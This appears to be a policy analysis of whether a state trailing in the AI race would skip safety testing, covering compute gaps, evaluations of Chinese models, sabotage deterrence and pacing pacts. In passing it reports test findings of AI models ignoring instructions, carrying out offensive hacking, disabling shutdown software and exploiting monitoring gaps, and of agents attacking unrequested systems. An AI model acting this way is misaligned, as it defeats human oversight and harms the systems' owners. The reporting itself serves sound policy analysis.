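The difference between individual sites can be even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. From the number and size of the cooling units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed and therefore how much power the computers could use. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it had installed.

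They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

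Huawei can't make up the difference quickly. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

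### Would skipping tests help China catch up?

Safety tests take weeks, and most estimates put China several months behind the United States. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, an order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 asks some American companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Government testers can work faster than that. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched the model, though it covered only hacking.

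Suppose that a trailing state saves one month by skipping tests and the leading state changes nothing.

| Estimate of the gap | Gap now | Gap after skipping tests | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | 2 months | 1 month | 50% |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months | 3 months | 25% |
| CAISI | 8 months | 7 months | 13% |
| Parekh | 9 months | 8 months | 11% |

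A leader who believed DeepSeek's figures might think that skipping a month of testing would almost close the gap, while one who believed CAISI's figures would see much less to gain. A company that exaggerates its progress could therefore make its own government more willing to gamble.

A state could save more time by ignoring test results than by skipping the tests. If a test finds a fault that takes three months to repair, deploying the system anyway saves those three months. But the state would usually gain that time only once, because some engineers can train the next model while others test the last one.

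Letting AI systems carry out AI research with few human checks is an exception, because it could save time with every new generation of systems. But these systems need chips both to run and to test their ideas, so a state with a seventh of its rival's computing power would struggle to overtake it this way unless it used its chips far more efficiently.

Rushing also does little to make up for a lack of chips in ordinary training. If a training run needed all of Colossus 2 for one month, Horinger would need about 14 months to do the same work. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese companies have partly made up for their shortage of chips by being more efficient. That has probably helped them more than skipping a month of tests would.

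### Copying the leader

Some of China's progress depends on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's own chips, talent and data from what it obtains from the United States by smuggling, distillation, spying and other means. The American company Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) treats this as one of many ways AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

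Copying can keep a state close behind its rival without giving it much chance of overtaking, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. A seven-month gap may therefore make China look more likely to win than it is. In the one-step version of the race, a lower chance of winning makes a gamble less attractive unless the danger falls too.

Copying is also a safer way to keep up than deploying a less-vetted system. If the United States stops the copying, China would lose that option just as it fell further behind. Its leaders might then be more desperate, but they would also be less likely to win by gambling.

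### What China's leaders have said and done

China's leaders have acknowledged that AI is dangerous. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable. In November 2024 he agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues fear that a losing state might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, but China won't do so if Xi keeps to that agreement.

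Such statements are only weak evidence of caution, because they are easy to make and a leader who knowingly gambled would also have to understand the danger.

China's binding rules are more substantial, but they would not cover a secret government project, the most likely setting for a gamble. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. These assessments deal mostly with the content a model produces. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in China.

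China's policy on chips suggests that its government is willing to wait. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have. This would help domestic chipmakers but slow Chinese AI in the meantime. A government that thought it had to win within a year or two would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get.

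Xi also has less reason to gamble because, as the entrenched ruler of a nuclear-armed state, he could probably come second without losing office. He could still fear that better American AI would eventually let the United States dictate to China, but that fear is as much a reason to invest heavily as to skip tests.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese companies differ in how they treat safety. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

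The model was openly available by late October, and it was still dangerous. The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI had the model study Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report.

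On 23 July 2026 the British and American testers publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot went ahead with the model's open release within days, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026). Moonshot had already said it would release the model by 27 July, so it had little time to respond to the warning.

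K3 was also well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In another test, K3 never took full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which their public versions keep, so criminals may find K3 easier to use even though it is less capable.

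A Chinese safety group has found problems closer to a loss of control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports the group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, though it had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. These results are worrying, but a developer growing more desperate should become more careless, and DeepSeek's models were becoming safer on these tests.

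Published safety assessments still seem to be rare. A 2026 article about Chinese AI on the Russian site SecurityLab reports only nine public risk assessments before launch among 857 releases. The other 848 may have been tested privately, and many may have been small models or minor updates.

Open release is a reason to doubt that China is gambling, because a government that expected a dangerous model to win the race would be foolish to let its rival download it. Open release does create a lasting risk, since users can strip out safeguards and, as UK AISI points out, developers can't withdraw copies already downloaded. But it gives China no exclusive advantage over the United States in return.

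### Other reasons for weak safeguards

Shortages of chips and money are one explanation. A company with few chips has to divide them between training, serving customers and testing, and tests bring in no revenue. Brookings contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. A poorer company might test less even if its government did not fear losing the race.

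Giving models away also makes business sense for a company that trails its competitors. Customers who won't pay for the second-best model may accept a free one they can run and modify themselves. Chinese companies compete on price too. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore have good reasons to release models openly whether or not China's leaders feel desperate.

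Weak rules matter as well. If the law mainly requires a company to control what its model tells the public, the company has less reason to test whether the model can evade shutdown.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If scarce chips are to blame, a company should test more once it has enough of them. If the rules are to blame, stricter ones should help even while China is behind. If desperation is to blame, testing should decline as the gap grows, even at companies with plenty of chips and under unchanged rules. None of the published tests can show such a decline, because each covers only one or two models at one point in time.

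### Europe, Russia and Ukraine

The European Union is further behind than China, but it has little reason to gamble. Ferguson counts only one real European AI company, France's Mistral, and says its most advanced model ranks 114th on one leaderboard. Skipping a month of testing would make no difference to a gap that large. Most European states are also allies of the United States, the leading state, so they have less to fear from its victory than China does.

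The EU has nevertheless moved to relax its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it proposed a delay until August 2028. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on European business.

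A delay could expose people to unfair or faulty decisions but would be very unlikely to cause an AI catastrophe. The proposal did not postpone the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Worry about falling behind probably influenced the Commission, but nothing suggests that any European leader was risking disaster to escape personal ruin.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has a stronger motive but much less opportunity. He said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russia's official strategy, revised in 2024, aims to develop the technology at home. He may also have reason to fear what would happen to him after a lost war. But Russia has no model near the frontier, and sanctions limit its access to chips. Releasing its best model early would be more likely to embarrass Russia than to win the race or endanger the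 world.

Russia's use of AI in its nuclear forces could be far more dangerous, and the Soviet dead hand is a precedent for it. No public evidence shows that Russia has let a modern AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but Russia would keep such a step secret and would not need a lead in AI to take it.

Arbel and Tokson note that Ukraine and Russia have both used drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has a military advantage. Ukraine adopted such weapons under much greater pressure than China faces over AI.

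Even so, Ukraine's drones don't fit the theory well. Defeat could threaten the country's independence, so a leader who cared only about the nation might also choose to use them. The danger is also local, because a drone that picks the wrong target can kill civilians or friendly soldiers but can't copy itself to other countries or take control of anything else. Ukraine shows that a state under attack will accept machines that make deadly mistakes, but not that it would accept a risk of global catastrophe.

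### The leading state cuts safeguards too

The United States has weakened its own safeguards while leading the AI race. Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden order that required basic safety reporting from AI companies. In May 2026 he postponed an order to create a voluntary review of new models, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. According to Ferguson, the version he signed on 2 June was weaker.

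Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth, a senior official, acknowledged the danger and argued for accepting it. If China's defence minister had said the same, many analysts would probably treat it as proof that China was gambling. But the United States is ahead, so the remark fits ordinary corner-cutting between rivals better than an attempt to escape defeat. A reckless decision by a trailing state therefore isn't enough to show that it is gambling, because a state that is winning can make the same decision.

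American haste could cause more harm than Chinese haste, because American companies have more capable models and far more chips. It could also make China more likely to gamble. If China's leaders expect the United States to deploy an unsafe system anyway, they will expect less protection from holding back.

### Signs of a deliberate gamble

For a state to gamble, someone with the power to take the risk on its behalf would have to decide to do so. In China, that might be an order from the Politburo or the military leadership to exempt a project from testing. A company's choice to release a model early wouldn't count unless the government had pressed for it. Such an order might leave traces, such as chips suddenly diverted from several companies to one laboratory, or safety staff removed from a project.

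The people who gave the order would also need to have known the danger. The best evidence would be a written warning they received beforehand, as Germany's leaders did in 1917. If a company's engineers never passed on their test results, that would suggest a mistake or a cover-up lower down.

Finally, caution should fall as the gap widens. To check this, researchers would need to track how long a state tested its most important systems before using them, and compare that over several years with the best estimates of the gap. They would also need to rule out other explanations for shorter tests. If American companies shortened their tests at the same time, both countries might have found faster methods.

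The American restrictions of November 2026 offer a chance to look for this pattern. If they widen the gap, Chinese developers might start to abandon precautions such as Z.ai's delay. But the restrictions also leave those companies with fewer chips, so they could test less because they lack chips rather than because they fear losing. Comparing companies that lost access to American technology with companies that never relied on it would help to separate these two causes.

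Changes in open release would be harder to interpret. Chinese companies might stop publishing their models because they had become more worried about misuse, or because the government wanted to keep its best systems for itself, as a state preparing to gamble would.

The lack of visible signs so far is only mildly reassuring. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a government is secretly gambling, and a 30% chance that such a gamble would produce public signs. Assuming no false alarms, seeing no signs lowers the chance of a secret gamble only to about 7%. Tests of public models can do little to lower it further, because a government could hide the system it was gambling on.

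## What could a trailing state do instead, and what would make it choose that?

A trailing state usually has safer options than deploying a less-vetted system. It can copy the leading state's advances, put more effort into using AI than into building the best model, or try to negotiate a deal. But a ruler in danger of a coup may find these options too slow. The best remedies therefore make it easier for that ruler to survive being in second place, or preserve the hope of catching up later.

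This comparison is rough, especially for the times:

| Option | Likely gain | Main danger | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or steal advances | Stays a few months behind | The leading state cuts off access | Months |
| Compete in using AI | Wealth and military strength without the best model | The leading state gains decisive power first | Years |
| Threaten sabotage | Deters or slows the leading state | Retaliation, or an attack based on a false alarm | Years to prepare, days to carry out |
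| Use military force | Destroys data centres or chip factories | War between nuclear powers | Days, but the rival can rebuild |
| Bargain | Shared benefits and less risk | The other side cheats | Months or years |
| Accept second place | Saves the cost of racing | Later domination, or loss of office | None |

### Copying and applying

Copying can work within months, as DeepSeek showed with its rival to OpenAI's o1, but the United States is trying to stop it. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

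A state that copies the leader's technology can still hope to win by using it better. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might adopt this "fast follower" strategy. Its leaders would be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to use the technology more effectively. They would then have little reason to attack American laboratories, because that would destroy the source of their own progress.

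James Fearon gives a reason to think this could work, which is that new military ideas are of little use until a country has made the equipment and trained people to use it. He suspects that the state that gains most militarily from AGI may be the one that uses it to make its defence industry more efficient, something that depends heavily on politics and organisation. Azerbaijan, for example, bought most of its drones abroad, and its early use of them helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

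In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) counts the costs of AI as well as the gains. Suppose the leading state gains 10 a year from AI but loses 5 to accidents and misuse, while the trailing state gains 8 and loses 1. The trailing state is better off by 2 a year, and the difference grows if it invests the surplus. This advantage helps only if the leading state's systems don't give it decisive power first.

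### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state can hold back a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to control superintelligence alone would endanger the others whether it succeeded or lost control of the system, so they would have good reason to stop it. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

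The idea should appeal to a trailing state, because disabling a data centre doesn't require a better AI system than the one inside it. If sabotage delayed the leading state by six months, it would cut an eight-month gap to two. Skipping a month of tests would save only one month. A state confident that it could stop a rival's breakthrough later would also have less reason to gamble now.

Critics doubt that the threat would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, point out that MAIM would require a state to strike a rival that had not attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, add that outsiders may not know when an AI project has become dangerous enough to stop, while a nuclear attack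 is unmistakable. Sabotage might also only delay the project.

Secrecy also makes retaliation harder. Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know who was behind it, so the threat of punishment deters such attacks less. That could tempt both sides into frequent small attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker might think that hitting a site in a third country is less likely to provoke a war than hitting one on the rival's own soil.

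The threat could even hasten a gamble, because a state that expects to lose its data centre next month has a reason to deploy whatever AI is running there now.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI, uses a similar threat to support an agreement. In its scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In announcing the plan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that they are recommending this scenario, not predicting it, and say that superintelligence would have arrived in it in 2030 without the delay. Governments would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the best. They would also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on joint regulation with China.

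If AI research were public, states would have much less reason to worry about hidden progress, and a trailing state that caught up would no longer need to gamble. But the leading state would have to give up its lead, and a government that expects to win has little reason to do that unless it takes the danger of catastrophe very seriously.

### Using force

An attack on data centres would be the fastest option, but probably the worst for the nation. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to a serious enough threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, so an attacker would be risking a catastrophe to prevent a defeat it could probably survive. The target could also rebuild, and the attacker might have to strike again. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply to both sides.

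Using force is also a poor bet for most leaders. Goemans estimates that war makes the leader of a mixed regime safer only if victory is likely. A leader who is almost certain to be removed might accept much worse odds, but might also accept a gamble on AI.

### Making second place bearable

A state that accepts second place loses little at first, and if it has nuclear weapons it may remain safe for a long time, but the difficulty is persuading its leader to accept. Goemans and Fey found that the stronger side can sometimes prevent a rival from gambling by offering concessions, and the arithmetic of the one-step race gives a rough idea of how much a concession would achieve.

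Suppose a trailing state's leader has an *e* of 0.6 and a 5% chance of winning with a less-vetted system, and the leading state promises a share of its AI profits that would offset half of what this leader would lose by defeat.

| How likely the leader thinks the promise is to hold | Enmity after the promise | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 4.1% |
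| 100% | 0.30 | 2.1% |

If a trailing state trusts its rival's promise to share the winnings, the risk of catastrophe it would accept falls by nearly three-quarters. But such a promise is hard to trust, because nobody could force a state with overwhelming AI power to keep it. The promise would be easier to believe if payments started before the race ended rather than after. The payments would also have to benefit the trailing state's ruler personally, since a richer country would do little for a ruler in prison.

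Promises not to overthrow a rival government face the same problem. Other leaders will have noticed that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and that eight years later NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow and kill him. Such promises also don't protect a leader from being overthrown by people at home. Foreign forces deposed only about 9% of the leaders in Goemans's data who lost office irregularly. A leading state might do more good by not humiliating the other leader in public, since defeat can set off a coup without help from abroad. In 1916 Lloyd George did the opposite, with peace terms under which Germany's rulers would have lost power.

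Lowering enmity looks like the most dependable remedy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, most changes can either raise or lower the danger, but more enmity never lowers it. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to build one first, while Russia might. But enmity between great powers changes very slowly.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal that doesn't depend on trust. The trailing state stops trying to reach transformative AI, the breakthrough that would end the race. In return, each time the leading state makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. The gap between them stays the same until the leading state makes the final breakthrough, which it keeps. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

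Both states gain from the pact. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both of them, and the risk is lower when only one is doing it. The trailing state also gets tested knowledge without doing the research itself, and the leading state is certain to win.

The deal can still fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, only a gap of two discoveries works:

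| Gap | Trailing state | Leading state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would rather race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Would share | Pact |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Would rather not share | Race |

In this example, the trailing state never stops research without the pact. Each round of research costs it 1 and adds 0.25 in expected harm from accidents. The round has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, which is then worth 0.45 in every later round. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, a round of research returns about 3.4 on average, against 1.25 in spending and expected harm, even when the state has no hope of winning. The pact gives it the same flow of knowledge free, so it accepts unless it has a good chance of overtaking. The leading state shares its knowledge only while it is worried about being overtaken.

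Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Discoveries come quickly.
- Each discovery is unlikely to be the final breakthrough.
- Ordinary advances are valuable, but not so valuable that the leading state would always keep them.
- Winning matters a great deal.

If ordinary advances are worth less, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race even without a deal. But no deal is possible if they are worth too much, however far behind the state is.

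The last condition is surprising. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the trailing state accepts the pact however large the gap is, but the leading state no longer fears a race enough to share. Lower enmity could therefore make a pact less likely as well as less necessary.

Paying the trailing state in cash is simpler than sharing knowledge, but the deal can break down. The gap keeps growing until the leading state is so far ahead that it can stop paying. The trailing state would want to start racing before then. The leading state would expect this and stop paying even earlier, and by the same logic the deal might never begin. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the trailing state stays close enough to threaten to race again. Cash works better in some other cases, particularly if discoveries are rare.

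The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Stafford and Trager's main precedent. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Several of these countries could have built a bomb within a few years. From 1967 the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

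It is unclear how much of that is due to the bargain. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States never committed to helping the countries that signed. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. Many of the countries that held back were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and China has no ally that could protect it in the same way with AI.

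It would also be harder to separate AI's peaceful uses from its dangerous ones. A reactor is clearly different from a bomb, but knowledge that improves a business assistant may improve a hacking system too. Stafford and Trager assume that shared knowledge is safe because the leading state has already tested it. That is doubtful for AI, since the recipient could remove the safeguards.

### When safer technology invites deployment

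Giving a rival better safety methods can backfire through risk compensation, if a rival that was waiting then decides to deploy. Whether this happens depends on enmity. In the table, two trailing states each have a 5% chance of winning. The one with an *e* of 0.3 accepts up to a 2.1% chance of disaster, while the one with an *e* of 0.9 accepts up to 45%.

| Chance of disaster if a state deploys | Danger from the state with *e* = 0.3 | Danger from the state with *e* = 0.9 |
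|---|---|---|
| 20% | None, because it waits | 20% |
| 10% | None, because it waits | 10% |
| 4% | None, because it waits | 4% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Better safety always reduces the danger from the desperate state, because that state would deploy anyway. The calmer state would hold back at a 4% risk of catastrophe but deploy at 2%, so that improvement creates a danger that did not exist before, and only further progress reduces it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also concludes from its full model that safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low.

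This is a weak reason to withhold safety research. A government that shares it can't be sure how desperate its rival is, and the harm from helping a calm rival is small compared with the benefit of helping a desperate one. In the table, moving from 4% to 2% adds 2 points of danger if the rival is calm and removes 2 if it is desperate. Moving from 20% to 4% removes 16 points if the rival is desperate and adds none if it is calm.

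### Why export controls can push either way

Controls on chip exports could make a gamble less likely by leaving the trailing state with no real chance of winning, but they could also leave it desperate and still capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* doesn't model export controls, but its comparison with runners near the end of a race suggests why that second outcome is a risk. The runners most tempted to cheat by cutting across the grass are those slightly behind, because runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating and those far behind give up.

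Timing also matters because controls on new chips leave a state with the ones it already owns, so they may worsen its prospects before they reduce what it can do now. The table uses the one-step race with a 10% chance of disaster and includes the chance that a state that waits will recover safely later.

| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance of recovery later | Gamble if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
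| No controls | 20% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Controls begin to bite | 20% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Controls have weakened the state | 5% | 0% | 0.67 |
| The state is out of contention | 1% | 0% | 0.91 |

A state with an *e* of 0.5 would wait if there were no controls, gamble soon after controls began, and wait again once they had weakened it. If the controls also made it more hostile, raising *e* to 0.7, it would gamble even after they had weakened it. The figures are invented, but they show why controls may be most dangerous in their early years. Loopholes that leave a rival just behind would prolong that dangerous period.

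Controls can also make a bargain harder to reach. If they widen the gap, the leading state has less reason to share knowledge, and if they anger the trailing state, that state has less reason to believe any promise. But a leading state with a longer lead has more room to slow down and test its own systems properly. The case for controls is therefore strongest if they work quickly and the leading state uses the extra time for safety.

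### The proposals to pace frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of AI. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

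His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies supported him and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

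Amodei also wanted to keep the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

Chinese officials replied mostly to that part. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the state-backed Global Times said the essay's talk of safety disguised a plan to hold China back. Neither reply shows that China opposes restraint. Xi had called for a global framework to govern AI, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had delayed a release on safety grounds the month before.

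Lizzi Lee, a China analyst quoted by ABC News, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it chips. Stafford and Trager's pact would reward the trailing state for holding back, whereas a slowdown that only preserved the American lead would require China to accept second place and get nothing in return. Trump's remark that weekend that "whoever wins AI, wins" can't have reassured China about coming second. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) nevertheless put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting planned for 24 September.

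In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay it by about two weeks if the company continued it.

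The United States could probably delay for two months without China's agreement and still be ahead, since most estimates put its lead at more than that. But Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback might recreate the conditions for a gamble, because China would be trailing an openly hostile rival with no prospect of a deal.

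*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs and ban dangerous research. Everyone could keep using today's safe systems. A trailing state would give up its chance of winning the race but would no longer have to fear losing it.

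### Hidden progress

Any such restraint is fragile if one side can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a delay between when a company builds a system and when its rival sees it.

How much the delay in detection matters depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, companies race even if they would find each other out immediately. When it is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay, because neither company would want to race even unseen. In between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short. This middle range ran from 0.5 to 1 in the earlier example. Suppose the danger there is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and the discount rate is 3. Restraint can then last with a delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. A leader who thinks the danger is small will therefore need much faster and more reliable checks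 on a rival.

Stafford and Trager are more hopeful that pacts can survive secrecy. In their model, some pacts hold even if the leading state can't see whether its rival is doing research, as long as accidents are damaging or the final breakthrough is far away. A trailing state that cheats has to pay for research whose results it could have had free, and an accident would expose it. Cheating on a large scale would also mean hiring many people and buying a lot of equipment, which is hard to hide.

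Evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. Inspectors from both countries would be more convincing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that governments would resist such inspectors because military and civilian AI are so closely connected that the inspectors would see economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example by using different hardware. That would make inspections less intrusive, but it would do little about a dangerous civilian system.
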